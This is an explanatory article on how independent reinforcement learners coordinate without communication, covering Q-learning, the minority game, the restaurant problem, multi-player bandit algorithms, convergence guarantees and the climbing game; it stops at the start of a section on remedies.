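# Coordination among independent learning agents without communication, and the effect of sharing limited history

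## Agents, games and kinds of history

Multi-agent learning is the study of several learning agents that act in one environment. One of its basic problems is coordination without communication. Each agent learns by trial and error from its own rewards, which depend on what the other agents do, and the agents cannot send each other messages. Computer scientists, game theorists, economists and statistical physicists work on the problem, mostly by simulating agents that play small games many times.

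For example, Gan (2026), in *Square-Root Regret for Adversarial Multiplayer Bandits without Collision Information or Shared Randomness*, considers several devices that share a limited number of radio channels. In each time slot, every device picks a channel, and any two that pick the same one block each other, so neither gets anything through. A device learns only how much it transmitted itself. If nothing got through, it cannot tell whether the channel was bad or another device was on it. A central planner would solve the problem by assigning each device a channel.

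Without a planner, can the devices end up on different channels when each adjusts only to its own successes and failures? And does it help to show them part of the past, such as how many devices used each channel in the last slot? This information can make coordination worse, because if every device sees that channel 3 was empty and moves there, they all collide.

### Independent learners and local feedback

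*The Dynamics of Reinforcement Learning in Cooperative Multiagent Systems* (Claus and Boutilier, 1998) distinguishes two kinds of learner. An independent learner estimates the value of its own actions from its own rewards and treats the other agents as part of its environment. A joint-action learner sees what every agent did and estimates a value for each combination of actions. If each agent has two actions, an independent learner keeps two estimates regardless of the number of agents, while a joint-action learner keeps four with two agents and 1,024 with ten. An agent may be an independent learner because it cannot see the others, does not know that they exist, or was designed to ignore them.

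An independent learner receives only local feedback, meaning information about its own action. The amount of information varies a good deal. Zhang, Botelho and colleagues (2025), in *Fair Dynamic Spectrum Access via Fully Decentralized Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, simulated a network in which a radio source gets 1 for a successful transmission, −1 for a collision and 0 for staying idle, and does not know how many other sources there are. Szczech, Wojnar and colleagues (2026), in *Can Bandits Learn to Share a Channel?*, used the same three values as rewards for nodes that share a single channel. Gan's devices get less information because they cannot distinguish a collision from a dead channel.

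When each agent treats the others as part of its environment, the standard proof that a single agent learns the true value of its actions no longer applies. The proof assumes that the environment's rules stay fixed, but they change as the other agents learn. For example, a free channel fills up once a neighbour discovers it. Claus and Boutilier point out that the method can still work if every agent's behaviour eventually settles, but the method does not ensure that it will.

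### Q-learning and the two exploration rules

Many of the simulations in this field use Q-learning. The agent keeps a number Q(s, a) for each state s and action a, a running estimate of the long-run reward from taking that action in that state. A state is whatever the agent perceives before it acts. Suppose the agent takes action a in state s, receives reward r and arrives in state s′. In the usual form, which Zheng, Ou and colleagues (2026), in *A brief review of evolutionary game dynamics in the reinforcement learning paradigm*, set out, it then makes this update:

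Q(s, a) ← (1 − α) · Q(s, a) + α · [r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)]

The maximum runs over the actions a′ available to the agent in the new state. The learning rate α, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the old estimate the agent replaces at each update. The discount factor γ sets how much future rewards count. An agent that perceives nothing before acting has only one state. If it also ignores future rewards, the rule reduces to Q(a) ← Q(a) + α · [r − Q(a)], the form that Claus and Boutilier used.

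For example, a radio with α = 0.1 and γ = 0.9 might have an estimate of 0.5 for channel 1 in the current state and a best estimate of 0.6 in the next state. If it transmits on channel 1 and succeeds, r = 1 and the new estimate is 0.9 × 0.5 + 0.1 × (1 + 0.9 × 0.6) = 0.45 + 0.154 = 0.604. If it collides, r = −1 and the new estimate is 0.45 − 0.046 = 0.404. One round moves the estimate by about 0.1 in either direction, and the radio gets no information about which neighbour caused a collision.

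The estimates do not settle what the agent should do next. Exploitation means taking the action that currently looks best, and exploration means trying actions in order to learn about them. Under the epsilon-greedy rule, the agent picks an action at random with probability ε and otherwise takes the one with the highest estimate. Under the softmax rule, also known as Boltzmann exploration, it takes action a with probability

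p(a) = exp(Q(s, a)/τ) / Σ exp(Q(s, a′)/τ),

where the sum runs over all its actions. The temperature τ controls the randomness. As τ goes to zero the agent always takes the best-looking action, and at a very high τ it ignores its estimates and chooses at random.

The two rules treat small differences differently. Suppose channel 1 now stands at 0.604 and channel 2 at 0.5. With ε = 0.1, the epsilon-greedy radio takes channel 1 with probability 0.95, and it would do the same if the gap were only 0.001. The softmax radio takes channel 1 with probability 0.53 at τ = 1, 0.74 at τ = 0.1, and almost 1 at τ = 0.01. When several agents learn at once, each agent's exploration also adds noise to the others' rewards.

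### Matching tasks and splitting tasks

In a matching task, the agents do well by choosing the same thing. In the simplest case in Claus and Boutilier, two agents have two actions each, and both receive 10 if their choices match and nothing if they differ. In a splitting task, the agents do well by choosing different things. *Opinion-Guided Layered Strategies for Decentralized Coordination* (2026) gives a small example in which two robots start between two charging bays that can each serve one robot. Both robots must commit at the same time, without knowing the other's choice.

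Suppose two agents each choose A or B. Let a be the payoff for A against A, b for A against B, c for B against A, and d for B against B. According to *Behavioral alignment in social networks* (2025), the game is one of matching (a coordination game) if a > c and d > b, and one of splitting (an anti-coordination game) if c > a and b > d.

With only two agents and two options, a game that rewards agreement differs from one that rewards difference only in its labels, since swapping "heads" and "tails" for one player turns the first game into the second. With more options, the games differ in substance. *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture* (2026) counts the pure Nash equilibria, the combinations of definite choices from which no agent gains by changing alone. With n options, the matching game has n and the splitting game has n × (n − 1). Splitting is therefore easy when options far outnumber agents,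 and two agents choosing at random among ten options will differ nine times in ten.

Splitting up stops being easy when there are about as many agents as places. Kets (2007), in *The minority game*, explains why coordinating to differ then seems harder than coordinating on one action. If all commuters expect the others to take road A, none of them takes it, so the shared expectation turns out false. In a matching task, the same expectation would lead everyone to choose A. Agents that have matched once can also repeat their choices, whereas identical agents in a splitting task that apply the same fixed rule to the same history will all make the same choice and fail to split. They need chance, different experience or different starting points to make them differ, a process called symmetry breaking. It may leave some agents permanently worse off than others, which gives those agents a reason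 to keep switching.

### El Farol, the minority game and the restaurant problem

Three splitting games recur throughout the literature. *Multi-Group Dynamics with Tolerant Switching in the Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem* (Harlalka and Griffin, 2025) places all three among the models that arise when communication systems share channels.

The economist Brian Arthur devised the oldest of these games, the El Farol bar problem. *Statistical Mechanics of Competitive Resource Allocation using Agent-based Models* (Chakraborti, Challet and colleagues, 2013) describes 100 people who would like to hear Irish music on Thursday evenings at a bar with 60 seats. Going is worthwhile only if the bar is not overcrowded, and each person decides separately each week whether to go. If everyone forecasts attendance by the same method, the forecast fails, because everyone stays home when it predicts a full bar.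 For a single evening, there is an equilibrium in which each person goes with probability 60/100. However, people would need to know how many others are deciding in order to use it, and customers can count the seats but not the people who stayed home.

Challet and Zhang, in *Emergence of Cooperation and Organization in an Evolutionary Game*, simplified this to the minority game. An odd number of agents choose between two sides, and everyone on the less crowded side wins a point. Their agents chose using fixed strategy tables, but the game does not require them. With 101 agents, at most 50 can win, which happens when the split is 50 to 51. If 100 agents choose the same side, only one agent wins, 49 fewer than the maximum.

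Volatility is the usual measure of how much of the resource the agents waste. Zheng, Cai and colleagues (2023), in *Optimal coordination of resources*, define it as σ²/N, where N is the number of agents and σ² is the average over time of (A − C)². A is the attendance at one side, and C = N/2 is that side's capacity.

The random baseline for volatility is the value that would result if every agent chose by flipping a fair coin. Each agent would then add 0 or 1 to the attendance with equal probability, giving a variance of 1/4. The flips are independent, so the variances add up to N/4. Mean attendance equals the capacity, N/2, so σ² = N/4 and volatility is 0.25 for any number of agents. With 101 agents, attendance typically misses capacity by about five. If attendance alternated steadily between 50 and 51, volatility would be 0.5²/101, or about 0.0025. If all 101 agents always moved together,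 it would be 25.25. Any value above 0.25 means that the agents' choices are positively correlated and that they would do better to ignore what they have learned and flip coins.

Some authors, including Chakraborti and colleagues, code the two choices as −1 and +1 instead of 0 and 1. This doubles every deviation and quadruples its square, so their coin-flip baseline is 1. Volatility does not show which agents win, so measuring turn-taking requires other tools.

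The third game, introduced in *The Kolkata Paise Restaurant Problem and Resource Utilization* (Chakrabarti, Chakrabarti and colleagues, 2007), has many places instead of two. N agents choose among N cheap restaurants, each able to serve one customer. If several agents arrive at the same restaurant, it serves one of them at random and the rest miss lunch, because trying another would make them late for work. In the original game, all the agents rank the restaurants the same way, so the better ones attract crowds. Everyone gets lunch in only N! of the N^N possible outcomes.

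Suppose each of N agents picks one of N restaurants at random. Each agent avoids a given restaurant with probability 1 − 1/N, so the restaurant is empty with probability (1 − 1/N)^N, which tends to 1/e, or about 0.37, as N grows. On average, then, a fraction 1 − 1/e of the restaurants, about 63%, are in use when N is large. The same fraction of agents eat, since each occupied restaurant feeds exactly one. The exact average is close to this limit even for modest N, at 65.1% for ten agents and 63.4% for a hundred.

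The baseline depends on what happens in a collision. *Extending the El Farol Bar Game with Partial Observability and Incentive Design* (Polenakis, Kastampolidou and Andronikos, 2026) uses a version in which customers who choose the same restaurant all go hungry, much as radio signals that collide are all lost. Only restaurants with exactly one visitor then count towards utilisation, and random choice yields 1/e, about 37%. A utilisation of 60% would be a clear success under this rule but slightly worse than chance under the original one. For the nodes of Szczech and colleagues, 1/e is an upper limit on fair random access instead of a baseline. If N nodes share a single channel and each transmits with probability 1/N, exactly one transmits in about 1/e of the slots when N is large. Agents that remain random and identical cannot exceed this limit, though agents can do so by taking turns.

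### Four levels of information

The amount of history that agents can see in these games varies, and four levels cover most of the experiments. The last column of the table gives the number of situations an agent could be in after one round of the minority game with 101 agents. A Q-learner that uses all the information it sees needs a separate set of estimates for each situation.

| Level | What the agent can respond to | Situations after one round |
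| --- | --- | --- |
| Own reward only | Its running score for each option | 1 |
| Own past actions | Its last choice and whether it won | 4 |
| Public totals | How many agents chose each side | 102 |
| Identified records | Which side each agent chose | 2^101, about 2.5 × 10^30 |

An agent that sees only its rewards can come to prefer one channel, but it cannot learn a pattern over time. Remembering its own actions makes such patterns possible. Zhang and colleagues give each radio its own recent choices and outcomes and a clock reading, so that two radios on one band could learn to transmit in alternate slots. Public totals can be exact or coarse. In the minority game of Zheng, Cai and colleagues, every agent sees the last round's attendance, while Challet and Zhang's agents learn only which side won. A joint-action learner needs records that show which agent took each action. It can keep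 them manageable by storing only how often each of the others has chosen each action, but it then loses the order of those actions.

Game theorists instead distinguish mainly between agents that see other agents' play and agents that do not. *On the Fragility of Efficiency* (2026) defines a learning rule as completely uncoupled if it uses only the agent's own past actions and rewards. This covers the first two rows of the table. *Independent Learning in Stochastic Games* (2021) calls such rules "radically uncoupled". A rule that is merely uncoupled may also use the history of everyone else's choices, according to *Uncoupled Learning Rules for Seeking Equilibria in Repeated Plays* (2013), but not the other agents' payoffs.

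### History as input and history as training data

An agent can use a record of past events in two ways. It can consult the record when choosing an action, as a driver might check yesterday's traffic report, or it can learn from the record by updating its estimates as if it had experienced the events itself. Learning from another agent's record is called experience sharing.

In *Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Tan distinguished information used to make decisions from information used for training, in simulations of hunters that chase prey on a grid. In one set-up, a scout tells the hunter where it sees prey, and the hunter uses the report as its current state. In another, a hunter that has caught its prey passes the whole episode, the sequence of its sensations, actions and rewards, to a second hunter, which replays it to update its own Q-values. Tan also let hunters exchange or average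 their learned policies, which shares what they learned without sharing the underlying episodes.

*Groups of AI agents underuse resources despite shared evidence of increased capacity* (Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari, 2026) is a recent example of the first kind. Its language-model agents choose between two simulated servers of limited capacity and share evidence of what is available. This shared record is a direct input to their decisions.

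Shared history can be used as an input or as training data, and the two uses fail in different ways. As an input, it enlarges the set of situations that an agent must learn to handle and gives every agent the same cue at the same moment. As training data, it leaves that set unchanged and helps agents improve their estimates faster, but agents that train on the same episodes drift towards the same estimates. Such similarity helps when agents must choose the same action, but either kind of sharing can slow symmetry breaking when they must choose different ones. Tan's episode-sharing hunters could each catch prey alone, so becoming alike did them little harm.

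### What "without communicating" rules out

In this literature, "without communication" means that agents exchange no messages and take no orders from a central controller. They may still have things in common before play starts, which can make coordination much easier. Gan's players have no shared source of random numbers, but they do have distinct labels, a common clock, and knowledge of the number of players and channels. In the easiest case, with as many channels as players, labels alone are enough to avoid every collision because each player can take the channel that bears its number. Identical agents without labels face a much harder problem, even though it is also described as coordination without communication.

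The phrase "without communication" also doesn't specify what agents can observe, and seeing what others did already gives an agent information from them. Zhang and colleagues therefore count it as implicit information sharing when a radio can sense transmissions in every band and identify who sent them. When records identify each agent, one agent can claim a channel by choosing it every round until the others avoid it. If the records show only how many agents chose each channel, this signal is harder to read but still present.

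Agents can send messages through local feedback alone if their designer gives them a code. In Gan's protocol, the receiver waits on an agreed channel, and the sender joins it to signal one value of a bit and stays away to signal the other. The receiver can infer from a positive reward that the sender stayed away. A zero is inconclusive because the channel may have been bad, so the sender continues until enough positive rewards have come through. Gan proved that the loss of players using this scheme, relative to the best fixed assignment of channels, grows only with the square root of the number of rounds. Up to logarithmic factors, even a central learner cannot guarantee slower growth. Bubeck and colleagues had conjectured in 2020 that this rate was impossible even for two players. Ordinary Q-learners start with no such code, but any experiment that adds public history to their local feedback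 also gives them more scope to influence one another, and some of the change that follows may come from that influence.

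## The view that an agent's own rewards are enough

The simplest view is that agents can coordinate using only their own rewards. On this view, each agent repeats actions that were rewarded and drops those that were not, and the group coordinates without messages or a public history. Sekaran and Sen (1994), in *Learning with friends and foes*, gave a practical reason to avoid relying on shared information. An agent that doesn't use it doesn't have to determine whether it is corrupt or outdated, or whether the other agents are reliable.

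### Two agents and two channels

Suppose two agents share two channels. Each agent earns 1 if it is alone on its channel and 0 if they collide. Both use one-state Q-learning with a learning rate of α = 0.1 and no weight on future rewards. All estimates start at zero, and each agent picks the channel with the higher estimate, choosing at random when the estimates are equal.

In the first round, the agents pick the same channel with probability 1/2. If they do, they earn nothing, their estimates stay at zero, and they choose at random again, so it takes them two rounds on average to pick different channels. Once they do, each earns 1 and its estimate for its own channel rises to 0.1. Its estimate for the other channel is still 0, so each agent keeps its channel without learning that the other agent exists, and its estimate for that channel climbs to 0.19, 0.271 and on towards 1.

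The outcome depends on the rewards. Suppose a collision gives each agent a reward of −1 instead of 0. If both agents start on channel 1, their estimates for it fall to −0.1, so both switch to channel 2 and collide again. The estimates for the two channels are then equal, and the agents go back to choosing at random. On average they need three rounds instead of two to end up on different channels, because every collision after a random choice leads to a second one on the other channel.

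If ten agents all redrew from ten channels every round until no two matched, they would need about 2,756 rounds on average, because all ten differ with probability 10!/10^10, or 0.00036. The learners in the example avoid this because settled agents keep their channels. If an agent has settled on channel 4 and an agent that is still looking lands there, the collision lowers the settled agent's estimate from 0.1 to 0.09. That is still above zero, so it stays. The other agent's estimates are all zero, so it draws again. When u agents are still looking, there are u free channels, and each of these agents lands alone on one with probability (u/10) × 0.9^(u−1). This is never less than 1/10, so all ten agents settle in under 32 rounds on average. With a penalty of −1, a single collision would lower a newly settled agent's estimate from 0.1 to −0.01, and the agent would leave its channel.

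### Musical Chairs

Real channels differ in quality, so the first free one may be a bad choice. Rosenski, Shamir and Szlak (2015), in *Multi-Player Bandits*, built an algorithm called Musical Chairs that deals with this. They worked on the multi-player bandit problem, in which N players repeatedly choose among K options with unknown average rewards and earn nothing when they collide. The usual measure of failure is regret, the total reward that the players miss compared with the best fixed assignment. Their players get a notice when they collide but do not know how many others there are. Each player does the following:

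1. For a fixed number of rounds, T₀, it picks channels at random. It records the average reward of each channel in the rounds without a collision, and it counts its collisions.
2. It works out N from the collisions. A player that chooses at random avoids a collision with probability (1 − 1/K)^(N−1). If there are ten channels and it collided in 27.1% of rounds, the remaining 72.9% equals 0.9³, so there are three other players and N is 4.
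3. It ranks the channels by average reward and keeps the best N.
4. It draws at random from these until it gets through a round without a collision.
5. It stays on that channel for the rest of the game.

Rosenski and colleagues proved that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the expected regret is at most T₀ · N + 2e²N². Neither term depends on the length of the game, so the players eventually stop losing reward. The proof assumes that every player runs the algorithm and that there is a gap in average reward between the Nth best channel and the next one. Most of the bound comes from the first term, which covers learning which channels are good. With ten channels, a gap just above 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula for T₀ gives about 144,000 rounds of random choice. The second term, which covers the players settling on separate channels, is only about 236 for four players.

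In an earlier routine, players gave up their channel after every collision and drew again. Boursier and Perchet (2022), in *A Survey on Multi-player Bandits*, explain that Musical Chairs is faster because a player who has settled on a channel ignores later collisions. They also describe simulations in which each player simply ran a standard single-player algorithm. The players did well on average, but in some runs the regret appeared to grow in proportion to the number of rounds. Whether local feedback is enough can therefore depend on the learning rule.

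The survey also covers a field test in Rennes, France, where Moy and Besson put a single-player algorithm on a device in a working radio network. The device chose among three frequencies and learned only from acknowledgements of its successful transmissions. Within 129 transmissions, its success rate was twice that of devices choosing at random. But only one device was learning, so the test is weak evidence about learners that must adapt to each other.

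Players can also coordinate without being told about collisions, because a positive reward proves that a player was alone on its channel. *Multiplayer bandits without observing collision information* (2018) modifies Musical Chairs to use this fact. If there are at least as many channels as players, a player fails to find a place within n draws with probability at most exp(−nμ/4K), where K is the number of channels and μ is the lowest average reward the player treats as acceptable. With ten channels and μ = 0.5, about 370 draws bring this bound down to 1%. With μ = 0.05 it takes about 3,700, because most zeros on a poor channel aren't caused by collisions.

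### Collisions as messages

*SIC-MMAB* (Boursier and Perchet, 2018) uses collisions as signals, whereas players in Musical Chairs learn to avoid them. Its players first run Musical Chairs to spread out, then hop through the channels in a fixed pattern. Each player uses the timing of its collisions to work out how many others there are and to get a unique number.

From then on, the players alternate between exploring and reporting. They explore in rotation so that nobody collides. A player sends player 3 a 1 by joining player 3's channel, which causes a collision, and a 0 by staying on its own channel. For example, after exploration phases of one, two and four tries, a player has tried a channel seven times, and its total reward from that channel, rounded to a whole number, fits into three bits. A total of 5 is 101 in binary, so the player collides, stays away and collides again. The players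 pool their results, discard channels that are clearly worse and end up on different good ones.

The reports are short compared with the exploration phases, which double in length each time. Regret therefore grows as slowly as it would under a central controller, up to a constant factor. Researchers had believed that doing without a controller must multiply regret by the number of players.

I would not count this as support for the view that own rewards are enough.

 

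After a round of reports, every player knows what every other player has found, so the players are in effect communicating. Boursier and Perchet themselves call this "hacking" the standard model. They also describe as unrealistic the method's requirement that all players start at the same moment. The players must run the same code as well.

Players that make no use of collisions perform worse. According to the survey by Boursier and Perchet, the extra factor equal to the number of players does apply to algorithms that ignore collision information, and these algorithms also rely on players having distinct numbers from the start. *Cooperative and Stochastic Multi-Player Multi-Armed Bandit* (Bubeck, Budzinski and Sellke, 2020) rules out signalling most thoroughly. With probability at least 1 − 1/T, its players never collide in a game of T rounds, so collisions cannot carry messages.

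Before the game, these players agree on a map that turns estimates of channel quality into an assignment of channels. This lets them coordinate without exchanging anything during play, when each player looks up its own estimates in the map. The players' estimates are close together because they are sampling the same channels, and players whose estimates fall in neighbouring regions of the map are still assigned different channels. Near a boundary, the players accept slightly worse channels to avoid choosing the same one. Regret grows in proportion to √(T log T), which is close to optimal, but the bound also contains a factor of K^5.5, or about 316,000 for ten channels. The players also need a public source of random numbers.

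Work from 2025 and 2026 compares decentralised players with a central learner that picks every player's channel and sees every reward. Such a learner is at least as strong a benchmark as centralised training, in which a designer trains agents together on pooled data and then lets them act separately. In *Distributed Algorithms for Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits with Collision*, Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) achieved near-optimal regret, both for the group and for each player, with communication that grows only as log log T, where T is the number of rounds. The value of log log T rises from about 1.9 to 3.0 as a game lengthens from a thousand rounds to a billion.

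The players in Gan face a harder problem, since channel quality can change arbitrarily and they aren't told when they collide. Even so, the bound on their regret is larger than the central learner's only by a factor equal to the number of players, ignoring logarithmic factors. An adversary could block their signals by setting rewards to zero, but the players would miss little reward in those rounds because little would be available.

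All this signalling needs a common clock. *Decentralized Asynchronous Multi-player Bandits* (Fan, Li and colleagues, 2025) lets players come and go without one. A newcomer's collisions can then garble messages, so players rely on their own records instead. Each player explores the channels it believes are free and marks one as taken if at least 85% of its checks there end in collisions. Once one free channel is clearly the best, the player settles there, but it occasionally tests the taken channels in case an occupant has left. Regret over T rounds grows as √(T log T) + log T/Δ², where Δ is the smallest gap in average reward between any two channels. Central algorithms for a fixed set of players achieve log T/Δ. For a million rounds and Δ = 0.1, these come to about 5,100 and 138, leaving out constants. The players lose much more than a central learner would, but their average loss per round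 still shrinks towards zero.

### Block pushing and gathering

Unlike bandit algorithms, plain Q-learning has no built-in rules for dealing with other players. It has still produced coordination in settings ranging from the minority game to pricing, where algorithms have kept prices high without exchanging messages. In an early example, *Learning to Coordinate Without Sharing Information* (Sen, Sekaran and Hale, 1994), agents learned to push a block along a path without knowing anything about each other.

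Sekaran and Sen describe the design in their companion paper. Two agents push a block across a square field, and each chooses how hard and at what angle to push. After every push, both receive a reward of 50 if the block is on the straight line to the goal, and the reward halves for roughly every five units the block strays sideways. Over 100 runs, the agents became more reliable after about 150 trials, and by about 400 they reached the goal in every run. The agents learned to push at different angles, but their combined force moved the block along the path.

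When the starting estimates were zero, the agents repeated their first path for the whole run, because every push earned something and the first action an agent tried was therefore the only one with a positive estimate. The same behavior solved the two-channel problem, where any free channel was as good as another, but here it kept the agents on a poor path. Sekaran and Sen started all estimates at 100, well above the 55.6 that perfect play could earn. Each action's estimate then fell once an agent had tried it, so the agents worked through all of the actions.

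Much of the coordination came from the reward, which followed every push and depended on where both agents had moved the block. When Sekaran and Sen gave two equally strong agents different goals, the block followed a path midway between the goals and reached neither. Even with a common goal, learning can be slow. *Efficient Training in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out that exploring agents often push from opposite sides, so the box barely moves and they learn little.

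In *Learning to Gather without Communication* (2018), El Mhamdi, Guerraoui and colleagues placed ten Q-learners at random on a ring of 13 positions, where each could step left, step right or stay. An agent earned 100 when more than 80% of the group was within one step of it and lost 5 when 10% or less was. Each agent saw what share of the group was in each of six sectors around it, to the nearest 10%, so it had at most 3,003 situations to learn, however many agents there were.

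After 5,000 practice cycles of 65 steps, the agents formed a group in about ten steps. After 75,000 cycles they needed about five, and nearly all of them stayed in the group most of the time. El Mhamdi and colleagues then put 100 trained agents on the ring without further learning. A group formed in 10.4 steps on average, though a few agents often failed to join it. A fixed rule that moved every agent towards the group's centre took 5.4 steps with exact positions and 12.1 with the learners' coarse view. The trained agents therefore did about as well as the available information allowed. But that information included where the others were, so the experiment does not show that agents can gather using their rewards alone.

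### Many agents that must agree

Agreement becomes harder when there are many options and none stands out. *Self-organization in a distributed coordination game through heuristic rules* (Agarwal, Ghosh and Chakrabarti, 2018) models N agents choosing among N identical restaurants, where each agent wants to be where most of the others are.

A simple rule without any learning can bring all the agents to the same restaurant. In each round, every agent draws a restaurant at random and moves there if it is at least as busy as the agent's current one. Restaurants that are busier by chance attract more agents, and the differences grow until everyone is in one place. The number of rounds this takes is about 8.5 times the number of agents, or roughly 8,500 rounds for 1,000 agents. Each agent needs to know how busy two restaurants are, which is more than its own reward but much less than a full public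 history. If agents could see attendance at every restaurant, they could all go to the busiest one in the second round.

Reinforcement slows this process. Agarwal and colleagues also let agents learn which restaurants to draw. After each comparison, an agent moved its probability of drawing the busier restaurant a fraction of the way to 1. With a fraction of 0.25 and 1,000 restaurants, one comparison raises that probability from 0.001 to about 0.25, so the agent soon stops looking elsewhere. After 10,000 rounds, 1,000 such agents were still spread over several clusters. They would all have met eventually, because an agent that compares two restaurants never moves to the emptier one.

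In another version, an agent chooses a restaurant with probability proportional to 1 + φn, where n is the number of times it has been there. An agent that has visited one of 1,000 restaurants ten times, and no others, returns with probability of about 0.01 if φ is 1 and 0.91 if φ is 1,000. When reinforcement is strong enough, agents can get stuck in separate clusters. Sticking with an early choice helps agents split up, but in a matching task it can leave some of them in the wrong place permanently.

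### Convergence guarantees

Simulations cannot prove that learning will always settle. A proof needs an environment that stays nearly constant for a while, and agents can provide this by learning and changing their behaviour at separate times. Each agent keeps its policy, its rule for choosing actions, nearly fixed for a long phase while it updates its Q-value estimates. Because the policies barely change, these estimates can approach their true values. At the end of the phase, each agent checks whether another policy would have done better and may switch before the next phase begins.

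Arslan and Yüksel showed in 2017 that Q-learning of this kind reaches an equilibrium in weakly acyclic games, according to *Satisficing Paths to Equilibrium, Generalized Weakly Acyclic Games, and Learning* (Yongacoglu, Hickey and colleagues, 2024). In these games, agents can get from any starting point to a pure Nash equilibrium through a series of switches, none of which makes the switching agent worse off, given what the others were doing. This class includes games in which all agents have the same rewards. It also includes channel choice with at least as many channels as agents, because colliding agents can keep moving to free channels until no collisions remain.

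Agents must sometimes keep a policy even when they see a better one. If two agents on channel 1 both find that channel 2 is free and both always switch, they will collide there, switch back and repeat this indefinitely. If each switches with probability 1/2, each attempt has a 1/2 chance of separating them.

Some games fall outside the class. If one player wants to match and the other wants to differ, the game has no pure equilibrium. Other games have one, but improving moves do not lead to it. Yongacoglu and colleagues give an example in which two players can get a reward of 9 each but may instead cycle among outcomes that give them 1 and 2. They can escape the cycle if a dissatisfied player sometimes tries an action that looks worse. The 2024 paper proves that Q-learning with such experiments reaches an equilibrium in a wider class of games.

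An equilibrium may still be a poor result. Suppose two agents earn 10 each if both choose A, 1 each if both choose B, and nothing otherwise. Both choosing B is an equilibrium, because neither agent gains by changing alone. An earlier method, Distributed Q-learning, was guaranteed to reach the team optimum, the best joint policy, only in teams where chance affects neither the states nor the costs. *Decentralized Learning for Optimality in Stochastic Dynamic Teams and Games* (Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel, 2019) gave the first such guarantee for independent learners in games whose states can change at random. In its method, agents remember how well they did in recent phases and use the best of those results to judge whether their current policy is good enough. The guarantee covers common-interest games, in which every agent strictly prefers the same joint policies to all others.

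In games with a single state, some rules lead agents to the best outcome for the group even when their interests differ. The survey by Boursier and Perchet describes one that Bistritz and Leshem adapted for channels whose quality varies from player to player. Each player is either content or discontent. A content player nearly always repeats its choice, and a discontent one chooses at random. With well-chosen settings, the players spend most of their time in the assignment with the highest total reward. But the right settings depend on the gap in total reward between that assignment and the next best, and the players do not know this gap.

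The guarantees for games with changing states require every agent to see the global state, though not the other agents' actions. When there is only one state, as in the simplest channel problems, seeing it gives an agent no information beyond its own rewards, but in other tasks this is a substantial requirement. Yongacoglu, Arslan and Yüksel cite a surface that moves small objects with jets of air, where a separate Q-learner controls each valve. The learners ignore one another, but an overhead camera gives all of them the object's current position and its position a moment before.

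## The view that independent learners usually fall short

Musical Chairs and the methods with convergence guarantees work because their designers planned for other learners. Ordinary Q-learning was not designed this way, and many researchers regard coordination among Q-learners as fragile. They accept that such agents sometimes do well, as the block pushers did. But the agents often settle on a poor joint outcome, or find a good one and then lose it, and a small change in the payoffs or the number of agents can make successful coordination fail.

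*Independent reinforcement learners in cooperative Markov games* (Matignon, Laurent and Le Fort-Piat, 2012) gives a widely used explanation of why independent learners fall short. It covers teams whose members all receive the same reward, so conflicting interests do not cause the failures it describes.

### Five obstacles

Matignon and colleagues name five obstacles to coordination:

- Choosing among equilibria: two agents earn 10 if both go left or both go right, and each can learn that both directions are good without learning which one the other will take.
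- Non-stationarity: a robot learns to lift the left end of a table because its partner lifts the right end, and then the partner changes ends.
- Noise: an agent's reward drops from 14 to 0, and it cannot tell whether its partner acted differently or it was unlucky.
- The other agents' exploration: a partner tries a random action, both agents lose 30, and the agent that did nothing unusual lowers its estimate of a good action.
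- Shadowed equilibria: two robots could carry a heavy crate together, but it falls whenever one of them lets go, so while both are still experimenting, each learns to carry small boxes instead.

The familiar problem with treating other agents as part of the environment is non-stationarity. Garrido-Merchán points out in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) that doing so is valid only while the other agents' behaviour is fixed.

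Exploration interferes more with learning as groups grow. If each of n agents explores independently with probability ε, at least one of them explores with probability 1 − (1 − ε)^n. At ε = 0.05, this is about 10% for two agents, 40% for ten and 92% for fifty. With fifty agents, each agent rarely sees what its action earns when all the others choose the actions they currently estimate to be best.

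Obstacles that are harmless separately can also cause serious problems when combined. Matignon and colleagues tested this in a game for two to five agents. The group earned 10 if at least half of its members played a and the rest played c, but lost 100 if too few played a. A safe alternative, b, earned 2. With fixed rewards and a carefully chosen exploration schedule, plain Q-learners found the best outcome in every trial at every group size. With noisy rewards, two agents still succeeded in every trial and three in 98%, but four succeeded in only 6% and five in 10%, even though the larger groups had more rounds to learn.

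### The climbing game

The standard example of a shadowed equilibrium is Claus and Boutilier's climbing game. Two agents each choose a, b or c, and both receive the amount in the corresponding cell. Each average is what an action earns against a partner that chooses at random.

| Row agent's choice | Column agent: a | Column agent: b | Column agent: c | Row agent's average |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
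| a | 11 | −30 | 0 | −6.33 |
| b | −30 | 7 | 6 | −5.67 |
| c | 0 | 0 | 5 | 1.67 |
| Column agent's average | −6.33 | −7.67 | 3.67 | |

The best outcome is 11, when both agents play a. But early on, both choose more or less at random, and a Q-learner's estimate for each action tracks that action's average reward. Action c has the highest average for both agents, so they settle on it at first and earn 5.

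If the agents stop exploring at this point, they stay there. If they continue, the row agent discovers that b earns 6 against a partner playing c, and switches to b. The column agent then discovers that b earns 7 against b, and also switches. Claus and Boutilier's learners took this path, from 5 to 6 to 7, which explains the game's name.

Once both agents play b, they do not climb any further, because an agent that tries a on its own earns −30. Suppose the row agent believes that its partner plays a with probability p and b otherwise. Its average payoff is then 11p − 30(1 − p) for playing a and −30p + 7(1 − p) for playing b, so a is better only if p is above 37/78, or about 47%. A partner that explores only occasionally plays a far less often than that. Both agents would have to switch to a at about the same time, and they have no way to arrange it.

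Large penalties make the problem worse, but agents can settle on a worse action even without them. Wei and Luke (2016), in *Lenient Learning in Independent-Learner Stochastic Cooperative Games*, give a version of the game with no negative outcomes, in which the agents earn 10 if both play *a* and 7 if both play *c*. Playing *a* earns nothing unless the partner also plays it, so its average over the partner's three actions is 3.33. The average for *c* is 4.33, because it also earns 6 against *b*. Agents that judge actions by their averages therefore drift to *c* and miss the reward of 10.

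Plain Q-learners found the payoff of 11 in 1,661 of Wei and Luke's 10,000 runs and in 16% of the trials by Matignon and colleagues. The two experiments were tuned separately and still gave similar results, so the low rate is unlikely to be an accident of one set-up. Designers of new algorithms still use the game, and *QSIM* (2026) includes it with the actions relabelled.

### Remedies and their costs

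The main remedies change how an agent responds to a reward that is lower than expected. An agent in a team has a reason to discount such rewards, since its partner may have been exploring. The remedies differ in how much of this negative feedback they discard.

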